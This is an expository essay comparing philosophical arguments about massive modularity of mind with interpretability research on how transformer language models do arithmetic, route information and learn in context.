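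A transformer's built-in constraints are of a similar kind. Its design fixes how information can move between tokens and layers but includes nothing about snakes, siblings or grammar, and its weights start out random. It therefore resembles the general learner that Cosmides and Tooby thought could not succeed. The premise that such a learner lacks information it needs mostly fails for a language model, because biologists have written down things no individual could observe, such as Hamilton's rule. This does not refute the argument about children, because a language model reads far more than a child hears, and the people who wrote its training text may have had the adaptations in dispute.

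The last reason is combinatorial explosion. Ten decisions in a row with five options each give $5^{10}$, or almost 9.8 million, possible courses of action. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a domain-general system, which they define as one with no specialised knowledge, has to evaluate every alternative it can define, and that this would take too long to escape a lion.

A trained network has plenty of content, so it is not domain-general in their sense. It also does not list alternatives. For a given context length, one pass through the layers takes the same amount of computation however many answers are possible. A hard problem makes a wrong answer more likely but does not slow the pass down. Training also avoids the combinatorial explosion, because the gradient gives a direction of improvement for every weight at once, without trying out combinations of weights. The explosion can return when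 a model writes out candidate solutions and checks them one by one.

### Samuels's library

All three reasons assume that a general mechanism has nothing specialised to work with. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, distinguishes two meanings of "domain-general". A mechanism may be general only in that it is not dedicated to one domain, or it may also lack innate knowledge or programs for particular domains. He concedes that a mind with only the second kind of mechanism would be a blank slate, and grants for the sake of argument that the human mind is not one. But the first kind could use innate information about kin, predators and food.

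He calls this the library model of cognition. In this model, perception and language may have modules, but reasoning depends on a few general processors that draw on many specialised bodies of knowledge. Unlike a module, which does the processing itself, a body of knowledge has contents that can be true or false and does nothing until a processor uses it. Someone who had Hamilton's rule in memory could apply it with the same reasoning system they use for everything else.

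The two models are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. In one standard test, Sally puts a marble somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the subject has to say where Sally will look. Samuels cites studies in which autistic people with normal IQs had considerable difficulty with such tests, while people with Williams syndrome, a condition that typically causes intellectual disability, routinely passed them. These results could equally reflect a module that works out what other people are thinking or a body of knowledge about minds, impaired in one group and intact in the other. People with Williams syndrome also failed harder tests of the same kind, and Samuels lists three explanations: a partly damaged module, an intact module that needs help from weakened general processes, or intact knowledge used by a weakened general processor. He thought the data were insufficient to choose between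 them.

Carruthers still keeps specialised processors in *Moderately Massive Modularity*. He argues that computation seems feasible only if each process has limited access to background knowledge, and that modules are the only known way to limit that access. His rejection of the library model therefore depends entirely on this argument.

A transformer is a little like the library in Samuels's model, with two important differences. Its MLP weights hold facts about many subjects, and its attention heads apply the same formula to all of them. But Samuels's model separates the reader from the books, whereas an MLP neuron both stores an association and applies it. The arithmetic neurons in Llama-3 are hard to classify, because a neuron that favours results with a certain remainder could count as a piece of knowledge or as a step in a procedure. A library's reader can also take down any book at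 any time, while the order of a transformer's layers and the order in which a fact appeared in training both limit what the model can retrieve.

Researchers can run an experiment on models that Samuels could not run on patients. Suppose that switching off a group of neurons stops a model from answering chemistry questions. A researcher could put the missing facts in the prompt and ask again. The model should recover if the neurons only stored chemical knowledge, but not if they carried out reasoning specific to chemistry. The model might also fail because it needs the neurons just to recognise the chemical terms in the prompt, but simple recognition questions about the same terms would help to check for that.

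### Design, animals and tractability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Carruthers's three main arguments from his 2006 book. The argument from design starts from the premise that evolution builds biological systems bit by bit. Carruthers argues that complex systems built this way must be assemblies of parts that can change separately. Since the human mind is such a system, he concludes that it is probably massively modular.

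A made-up example shows why separate parts would help. Suppose a random mutation has an even chance of harming each function it affects. A mutation that affects one function is harmless half the time, but one that affects ten is harmless only about once in a thousand times ($0.5^{10}$), so improvement almost stops.

Woodward and Cowie reply that many traits cannot change separately. Skin colour can evolve with little change to the rest of the body, but the number of lungs can't, because the genes and developmental processes that produce two lungs also give the body its left-right symmetry. Many mental abilities may also be unable to change separately. Across species, brain structures grow or shrink together in predictable proportions, so selection may be unable to enlarge one region of the cortex to suit one task.

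In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, his side of the same exchange, Carruthers allows for some of this. He expects modules to be "kludges" that evolution built from whatever already existed, and he accepts that they may share parts. This makes his view more biologically realistic but weakens the argument, because the more parts two modules share, the less freely either can change. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that a modular mind is not necessarily the best design, and that even if it were, this alone would not show that it evolved.

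The key premise does not hold for a trained network. A mutation changes a few genes without regard to whether the change helps, and selection then keeps or discards the result. A step of gradient descent normally changes all the trainable weights, each in the direction that lowers the total error on the current batch of text. If a change to one weight would help nine tasks and hurt a tenth, the same step can adjust other weights to limit the damage. Training can therefore improve a network whose parts all depend on each other.

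Interference between tasks could still create a similar pressure towards specialisation. When two conflicting tasks share weights, training on each partly undoes progress on the other, and separating them removes the conflict. But this pressure is weaker than the one in the argument from design. It acts only on tasks whose gradients conflict, and the model can use separate weights for two tasks only if it can tell from the input which one it faces. Training experiments are needed to measure how strong the pressure is in practice.

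Carruthers also argues that human minds are probably massively modular because animal minds are, and human minds are incremental extensions of animal minds. His examples of specialised animal learning include the desert ant, which works out the distance and direction of food from its nest by dead reckoning. The philosopher Robert Wilson objected that such evidence shows domain specificity, which Carruthers's modules do not require. He also pointed out that each small extension of a mind might preserve massive modularity while a long series of them loses it. The title of his commentary, *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink* (2008), suggests that he thought Carruthers defined modules too loosely.

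A language model trained from random weights has no ancestor in this sense, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The nearest thing to an ancestor is a model that a company trains further for some purpose, such as conversation. If the original model relied on narrow mechanisms, the new one probably does too. Wilson's point about long series also applies here.

In the argument from tractability, Carruthers claims that a process is feasible only if some information is inaccessible to it. Since the mind is a computer and all its processes must be feasible, he concludes that it must consist of modules. Samuels objects that a process can have access to all information without reading all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds a gap in the last step, because even if modules have to be cut off from some information, a process can be cut off in this way without being a module.

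In *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity*, republished in Spanish in 2008, Carruthers accepts that research on simple heuristics, rules of thumb that use little of the available information, undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity as philosophers usually understand it. He concludes that the notion of a module needs revising, but still thinks the human mind must be massively modular in some well-motivated sense.

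A transformer is a strong counterexample to the premise, because it reads everything in its context. Carruthers writes that a processor with access to all of a person's beliefs would face "an unmanageable combinatorial explosion". That is true of a processor that considers every *combination* of beliefs, since 1,000 items have $2^{1000}$ combinations, but an attention head only compares pairs. For a context of 1,000 tokens it makes about half a million comparisons, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. The drawback is that the model may fail to combine the items it has compared, as Detkov and colleagues showed with multi-step questions.

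Carruthers considered networks without local representations but dismissed them, arguing that their successes were mostly in pattern recognition and that they could not explain learning from a single example. Both objections are now much weaker, because language models write programs, prove theorems and can use a fact that appears once in the prompt. This doesn't show that they learn the way animals do, but one can no longer reject distributed networks as too weak to reason.

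### How thin a module can become

In his 2006 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers first drops encapsulation, speed, shallow outputs and innateness from Fodor's nine marks of a module. That leaves "isolable function-specific processing systems", nearly all of them domain-specific. They work automatically in particular neural structures, and the rest of the mind may be unable to inspect their inner workings. Later in the book he also drops domain specificity, automatic operation and exclusive use of neural parts. A module is then a system that damage can impair separately and whose inner workings are hidden from other systems.

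In their 2006 review *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban require even less of a module. They define it as a functionally specialised mechanism, one that evolved to do a particular job and accepts inputs of a definable form. They say domain specificity follows, because such a mechanism can process only inputs in the right format. By this standard even modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", is domain-specific, since it works only on statements of that form. They think it is unhelpful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular and would rather ask what it computes.

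Barrett and Kurzban's definition of a module makes massive modularity far easier to defend but much less informative about generality. Under their definition, a mechanism that applied modus ponens to law, cookery and geometry would be a module, but it would also be general, because it performs the same computation across unrelated tasks. A language model could therefore consist entirely of modules and still get its range from a few general mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby's older claim, that mechanisms are specialised by subject matter, is the one that conflicts with this possibility.

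According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022) think that the two sides of the massive modularity debate mean different things by "module", and they trace the whole dispute to a confusion of levels. Supporters of massive modularity describe what the mind's parts do, so by "module" they mean a functionally specialised mechanism. Opponents describe the mind as an agent with beliefs and goals, and by "module" they mean a part that the agent cannot influence, which is roughly Fodor's encapsulation. A system can easily be a module in one sense and not in the other.

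Egeland (2024) answers that most supporters take modules to be domain-specific as well as functionally specialised. Some opponents also treat domain specificity as the main issue, so he concludes that there is still a real disagreement about how much of the mind consists of domain-specific mechanisms. He is right about Cosmides and Tooby, whose arguments are all about domains. He is less clearly right about Barrett and Kurzban, who do call modules domain-specific but define a domain so broadly that nobody could deny it.

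Loose definitions also affect how researchers interpret experiments. In a reasoning test called the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to see whether anyone has broken a rule. Given the rule "If you have worked for 15 years then you receive a pension", people who imagine they are workers tend to look for employers who withheld a pension, while those who imagine they are employers tend to look for workers who got one undeservedly. Cosmides attributed such results to a mechanism for detecting cheats in social exchanges. Woodward and Cowie accept that people reason differently about such rules, but deny that this shows a mechanism that is innate, encapsulated or can be damaged separately. They argue that evolutionary psychologists often find evidence for a module in a loose sense and then assume these other properties without argument.

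Carruthers answers that successful predictions support a theory even when they don't prove it, and he cites a report of brain damage that impaired reasoning about social contracts but not about dangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such impairments come with other social difficulties, which suggests that the damaged system is not specific to detecting cheats. In 2023, the philosopher David Villena proposed valuing massive modularity as a way to generate hypotheses about the mind instead of as a claim about what the mind consists of.

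### Sending inputs to the right specialist

Fodor raised a difficulty, called the input problem, for any mind made entirely of specialised modules. Suppose it has one module for triangles and another for squares. Something has to sort the shapes and send each to its module, so the sorter must accept both triangles and squares. If the sorter is itself a set of narrower modules, these need a sorter too. Fodor argued that some mechanism must therefore be more general than the modules it serves.

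Clark Barrett's reply compares specialised mechanisms to enzymes. A cell holds many kinds of molecule in a common pool, and each enzyme binds only to molecules that fit its shape, so no sorter is necessary. In what he calls enzymatic computation, perceptual systems put their results in a shared workspace. Each specialised system responds to the results that match its template and returns an output that other systems can use. Barrett and Kurzban point out that light and sound both reach the eyes and the ears, yet nothing has to direct the light to the eyes. They also distinguish between what a mechanism has access to and what it processes. A search engine, for example, has access to the whole internet but does one specialised thing with it.

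The residual stream of a transformer resembles this workspace quite closely. Every neuron in an MLP block receives the same vector and responds when the vector matches its key, and later parts of the model can read what the neuron writes. A model could therefore contain thousands of narrow mechanisms without a separate device to choose between them, and the mathematics of an ordinary MLP block shows that this arrangement works.

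An enzyme converts the molecule it binds, whereas a neuron adds to the incoming vector and leaves the original in place, so many neurons can respond to the same input. Neurons also respond by degrees instead of fitting their inputs tightly as enzymes do, and superposition causes partial matches with the wrong inputs. A neuron can't respond to a result that appears after its layer has run, while an enzyme can act whenever its molecule turns up. Some transformers, known as mixtures of experts, also have something like the sorter that Fodor thought unavoidable, a small learned network that sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks.

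Barrett's enzyme model works best where inputs differ in some simple physical way, as light and sound do. Social exchanges share no colour or shape, so a mechanism for detecting cheats can respond only after something else has classed the situation as an exchange. Similarly, a transformer neuron with a key for broken promises is useful only if earlier layers have detected that the text describes a broken promise. Either a general mechanism that handles text on all subjects does this detection, or many narrow mechanisms each recognise part of the pattern. Barrett's model shows that a general sorter is unnecessary, but the processing before that stage may still need general mechanisms.

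### Combining what the specialists produce

People also combine ideas from different domains, as when someone plans a wedding around the weather, the budget and a family feud. If every mechanism handles one domain, it is unclear what combines their results. Carruthers calls this the domain integration problem and proposes that the language system combines them. A sentence can contain words for any subject, so several specialised systems could contribute to one sentence and then receive it back as input.

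The main evidence Carruthers gives is a set of experiments on disorientation. Rats saw food hidden in a corner of a rectangular enclosure and were then disoriented. They searched equally often in the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls, even when a strong scent or pattern on one wall distinguished the two. Children under six or seven made the same mistake in a room with one coloured wall. Adults normally didn't, but they did while repeating speech as they heard it, which occupies the language system. Repeating a complex rhythm did not have this effect. Language seems to help people combine the shape of a room with the colour of its walls, but one sort of task is limited evidence for a theory of all flexible thought.

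Woodward and Cowie object that any module with this job would have to judge which of the other modules' outputs matter, decide what outcome is desirable, and work out which actions would bring it about. A system that can do all that is in effect Fodor's central processor, and it faces the same problem of combinatorial explosion.

Carruthers gives a partial answer with a simple model of practical reasoning. The module takes the animal's strongest current desire, P, and searches for a belief of the form "if Q then P". If Q is something the animal can do now, the animal does it. If not, the module searches for a belief of the form "if R then Q", and it stops after a fixed number of steps. Any belief can be an input, but the module does very little with it, so the computation stays manageable. Carruthers admits that people reason in many more ways than this and mix all kinds of content. He counts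 the system as a module, but it is a good example of a general mechanism, since it would serve hunger, courtship and escape alike.

When a language model writes out its reasoning, language helps integrate its computations by carrying a result from one pass to the next. This only partly resembles Carruthers's proposal, in which specialised systems depend on language to combine their results, because all the parts of a transformer already share the residual stream. Models can answer some two-hop questions from memory without writing anything down, which would be hard to explain if they could combine facts only through text.

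### Parts with more than one job

The philosopher Michael Anderson objects that most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in many tasks from different domains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that an area researchers once thought was for recognising faces is also active when people look at cars and birds. Broca's area, which they associated with producing speech, also plays a role in recognising actions and imagining movements. Mechanisms that evolved or developed for one purpose also come to serve others, which Anderson calls neural reuse.

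Woodward and Cowie think evolution normally works by reusing what already exists. Feathers first kept animals warm and only later helped them to fly, and the same family of genes controls how a chicken's legs and wings develop. They conclude that psychologists cannot simply list the mind's tasks and assume that each has its own mechanism. The tasks also overlap. Estimating how many objects are in view requires telling them apart, which requires seeing depth and edges, and other tasks depend on those abilities too.

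The main reply is that a module does not need its own region of the brain. Anderson himself thinks that systems could be domain-specific and encapsulated while using the same regions, and Carruthers allows modules to share parts. Carruthers adds that damage to the links between shared parts could impair one module and spare another. The philosopher John Zerilli, however, argues that the units of the brain that can be damaged separately have little in common with the modules Fodor and Carruthers describe.

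Transformers can easily reuse parts across tasks, because every later layer can use the output of earlier ones and gradient descent strengthens any connection that lowers the error. But two tasks can share a part without sharing a computation. A brain region that responds to both faces and cars might pick out fine differences between similar objects in both cases, which would make it a general mechanism, or it might contain separate groups of cells for faces and for cars, too close together for a scanner to distinguish. The same ambiguity arises in language models, both in whole MLP blocks and in single neurons. In a model, however, a researcher can copy a shared part's activity from one task into the other and check whether it still serves the same function.

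## Single behaviours that rest on many narrow rules

Arithmetic suits this kind of analysis because people know a short procedure that solves every case, and researchers can check whether a model uses something similar. Column addition, for example, needs only a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on such an algorithm or memorised answers. These heuristics are partial rules, like those that Naganna and colleagues later found in Llama-3.

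The study covered GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, mainly the one with 8 billion parameters. These models are old (GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama 3 from 2024). They treat every number up to a few hundred as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer in one pass.

### The rules behind 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the components involved in arithmetic. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", for example, they replaced a component's activity with its activity on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. In the smaller Llama, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 were enough for multiplication. Of the three heads used for all four operators, one copied the first number to the last position, one copied the operator and one copied the second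 number. MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards then produced the answer.

To check the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activity and computed its faithfulness:

$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M)-NL(\emptyset)}$$

A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token, and $NL$ is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. The formula compares the circuit $c$ with the full model $M$ and with a model in which every component has average activity ($\emptyset$). The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operators. The score is only a proxy for accuracy, since a circuit that slightly preferred 157 to the right answer, 158, would still score well.

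The next step was to look inside the MLP blocks. Keeping the 200 most influential neurons in each later layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for correct arithmetic. That makes 3,200 neurons per operator. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt, and many of the plots showed a recognisable rule:

| Kind of rule | When an example neuron responds |
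|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | The tens digit of a sum is 6 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers in a subtraction are equal |
| Several results | The result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron with a rule about the result usually raises the logits of the numbers that fit that rule. Other neurons respond to one operand, for instance when the first number is even, and often pass this information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers.

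No single rule picks out 158, but a combination can. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number with 5 as its tens digit. Then only 158 gets three points, while 151, 168 and 258 get two each. In the model, many more neurons contribute, by unequal amounts.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule, but it was fairly lenient. It tried many possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and accepted a match if 60% of the prompts that fitted a rule were among those to which the neuron contributed most. The ablations are therefore more persuasive. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the rule, and by a smaller average on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall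 to zero because other rules still supported the right answer and some neurons miss cases that their rule should cover.

For each prompt, they also switched off the neurons whose rules applied to that sum. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same was true at every training checkpoint they tested, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

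The smaller Llama got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. In a comparison of 50 prompts it got right and 50 it got wrong, the prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less in total. This suggests that the model fails because its rules give too little support to the right answer rather than because it lacks a suitable rule, though both the difference in logit and the sample were small.

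Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, which makes the four operators look more separate than they are. The figure seems to come from an average overlap of 54% between the operators' neuron sets, measured by the Jaccard index. For two sets of 3,200 neurons, an index of 0.54 means about 2,240 neurons are in both, or 70% of each set. Most of the important neurons for one operator therefore also matter for another, though the same neuron may follow a different rule for each.

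### Addition as the turning of clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, and argued that all three use one compact method.

The method depends on how the models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity for a number $a$ is close to

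$$\text{helix}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ turns these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. Each sine and cosine pair is like a hand on a clock with $T$ hours, and the first term is a position on a straight line.

To add 26 and 68, the model would turn each clock by both numbers. On the ten-hour clock, 26 is at 6 and 68 is at 8. Together they make 14 hours, which puts the hand at 4, the last digit of 94. The hundred-hour clock gives 94 directly, and the line can separate 94 from 194. A network can turn a clock by multiplying and subtracting, since

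$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for both addends to the last position. MLP blocks 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into logits for the answer.

Several experiments support this account. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched a number's real activity into an altered prompt, the right answer's logit rose by up to 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for an ordinary polynomial. They also replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with periodic formulas and held all other neurons at their averages. This gave about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

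The model also places numbers along a line, but the line isn't precise enough to replace the clocks. A straight line fitted GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), yet adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A little noise can confuse 94 and 95 on the line because they are neighbours, but they are on opposite sides of the two-hour clock.

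Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model carries out the multiplication in the formula. They also found that the helix of the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 than in the two older models, and they think Llama probably uses modified algorithms.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about whether to describe when each neuron is active, as the rules do, or what a group of neurons computes, as the clocks do. A neuron that reads the ten-hour clock will respond most strongly to sums with a certain last digit, so the procedure of Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit-pattern rule. A neuron that reads the line or a slow clock will respond to a range of sums.

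Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give the best evidence that both descriptions can fit the same neurons. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

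The 28 neurons form separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron can be pictured as an arrow on a clock with as many hours as its cluster's period. The arrow's direction is fixed, and its length depends on the neuron's activity. For 18 + 4, the arrows on the five-hour clock add up to one that points at 2, the remainder of 22 divided by 5. No single neuron in the cluster computes that remainder. Two neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

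Llama's neurons also multiply two readings of the residual stream, which GPT-J's simpler neurons don't do. For questions about hours, months or weekdays, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one reading from each of the two quantities. This could be the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark were looking for, although in plain sums each reading combined both numbers.

The two accounts still differ on how organised the mechanism is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of unrelated rules, but the arrows in a cluster have to fit together to point at the right answer, so "bag" understates how organised what the model has learned is. But the clocks found so far don't explain everything. A neuron for results divisible by 8 has no obvious place among them, and Feucht and colleagues examined 28 neurons in one layer, compared with 3,200 in the earlier study.

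The labels are also somewhat unstable. Naganna and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3 that were common to digits, word problems and code, and labelled each one separately in the three formats. In the 8-billion-parameter model, only 54% of the shared addition neurons received exactly the same labels in every format, compared with 20–25% for the other operators. Partial agreement was much higher, as one might expect if the labels impose sharp boundaries on responses that vary by degrees. About four-fifths of the labels for sums in digits concerned the result, not the operands, so the model has already combined the two numbers to some extent by the time these neurons respond. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem.

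### Several mechanisms within one task

Behaviours other than arithmetic also seem to involve collections of rules. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines several candidate rules in advance, including the correct one, and tests which best predicts a model's behaviour. If the model is comparing 900 metres with 2 kilometres, for instance, a rule based only on numbers would favour 900 metres, while a rule based only on units would favour 2 kilometres. Unlike labelling neurons, this approach tests the heuristics directly against the correct rule.

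A model may also handle different examples of one task with different circuits, and the usual methods can hide this. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt gives the contents of several boxes and the model has to name what is in one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on binding, which is worse than having no circuit. The binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

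They then searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, so by the usual test it would count as one mechanism that does both. But only 28% of its connections belonged to both the addition and binding circuits, while 15% belonged only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the binding circuit. The 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues report for components may also not reflect a single mechanism, because that circuit pools the heads for four operators.

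To see whether this happens within a task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. They changed the wording, complexity or subject matter but kept the underlying problem. Besides addition and binding, they used sequence completion (continuing a repeated sequence) and indirect object identification, where the model has to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they tested whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other:

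| Task | Both circuits work | Only one works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms within a task. The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two did not work for three. In other cases, the circuits seem to change gradually. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, and circuits for neighbouring positions shared the most connections.

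Even the circuits that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45. If two circuits are the same size, that means they share about 62% of their connections. The "different mechanisms" here therefore use many of the same parts, arranged differently.

Rai and colleagues found no addition pair in which both circuits failed, even though addition is the best-known example of a bag of rules. However, they had only five addition pairs, and they treated each MLP block as one unit, which would hide any differences between neurons in the same block.

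### When a set of rules is an algorithm

A complete list of narrow rules can be an exact algorithm. One example comes from Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* emphasises, researchers never gave it the rules of the game or showed it the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a neuron, found in earlier work, with this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

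In Othello, a player captures a straight run of the other player's discs by enclosing it between a new disc and one of their own already on the board. The neuron's rule will sometimes be wrong, because the move at A4 may have captured discs along another line. A rule that also checked who owned the three squares would be exact. By a simple count, the board has 1,036 combinations of starting square, direction and length of run, so about a thousand such rules would track every capture in any game. Calling that set a bag of rules or an algorithm would be largely a matter of taste.

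Addition is different because numbers have no upper limit. Within a fixed range, a few kinds of rule are enough. If some neurons determine the last digit and others narrow the result to ten consecutive numbers, only one answer remains. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has two pathways that work roughly this way. But a finite list of rules about whole numbers can't cover every sum. Column addition can, because it uses the same hundred single-digit sums and the same carrying rule at every digit place. Each of those sums is as narrow as a heuristic, so a good test of whether a model has a general algorithm is whether it reuses its rules in this way.

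Within a single forward pass, models appear to use separate mechanisms for each digit of a sum. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely distinct groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and two other model families. While a model computed 347 + 231 = 578, replacing the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773 could change the answer to 573. Such swaps produced the intended number in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds in the smaller Llama, and less often in the larger one.

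Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence of structured computation that goes beyond heuristics. The computation is structured, but it also resembles the three-adder model, with one adder per digit place instead of one per format, and none of it would extend to a fourth digit. Their main experiments also avoided sums that need carrying. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) questions whether the addition circuits found so far capture what models do, because carrying is essential to the procedure. Clocks avoid some of this difficulty, since the hundred-hour clock gives 94 for 26 + 68 without a separate carry from 6 + 8.

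A model that writes a long number one digit at a time can use the same weights for every digit. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a newer model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate the carry from columns that it has not yet reached. Its activity seems to track a continuous quantity:

$$\Phi_p=\sum_{j\ge 1}\frac{r_{p+j}}{10^{j}}$$

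Here $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right of position $p$. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so $\Phi$ at the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry of 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some noise. If so, its mistakes should cluster where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, and they did. The results were similar at other positions inside the number, which suggests that the model uses one approximate procedure for all of them.

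Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, and all three did worse as numbers got longer. Between 63% and 92% of their errors came from misaligning digits or from mishandling close carries, either by carrying when a column adds up to 9 or by failing to carry when it adds up to 10. The close-carry errors largely fitted a formula in which each close carry goes wrong independently with probability $p$, so a sum with $n$ of them comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.02$, a sum with 20 close carries would be right 67% of the time. These errors look more like a general procedure carried out unreliably than like a list of rules with gaps.

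Clock-like representations alone don't establish that a model has such a procedure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training improved a model's periodic representation of numbers, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. The paper acknowledges that part of this failure may come from representing longer numbers rather than from applying the rule. Still, a model could have every clock-like representation that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, add any two numbers below 100 correctly, and have no method for adding longer ones.

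## Single mechanisms that serve many tasks

To find out whether a mechanism is general, researchers usually identify the components a model uses for one task, then check whether those components do the same job in other tasks. Most of the mechanisms that have passed some version of this check are small groups of attention heads that copy, select or compare information supplied by the rest of the model.

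### Heads that copy and heads that identify a task

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions a Mr Ferrabosco, and the tokenizer splits the name into "Ferra" and "bosco". When "Ferra" appears again, the induction head raises the logit of "bosco". It relies on an earlier head, which adds a record of the previous token to each position, so the key at "bosco" encodes "comes after Ferra". The induction head's query at the second "Ferra" matches that key, and the head copies the token at that position. None of this depends on what the tokens mean, so researchers can identify induction heads by testing the model on repeated random sequences.

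*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. As Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, recount, the first evidence came from small models. In-context learning improved at the point in training when induction heads appeared, and removing the heads impaired it. But the measure was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th:

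$$\Delta = L_{50}-L_{500}$$

Here $L_n$ is the prediction error at token $n$. A model has more earlier text to copy from by the 500th token, so it could do well on this measure just by copying.

Copying is not enough for a prompt such as "Peru: Lima, Norway: Oslo, Egypt:", because Cairo appears nowhere in it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports heads that help with such tasks and attend mostly to the answers in the examples (here Lima and Oslo). To score a head, researchers shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer follow a rule. They then replace the head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. The average outputs of the best heads add up to a function vector for the task:

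$$v_t=\sum_{a\in A}\bar a^{\,t}$$

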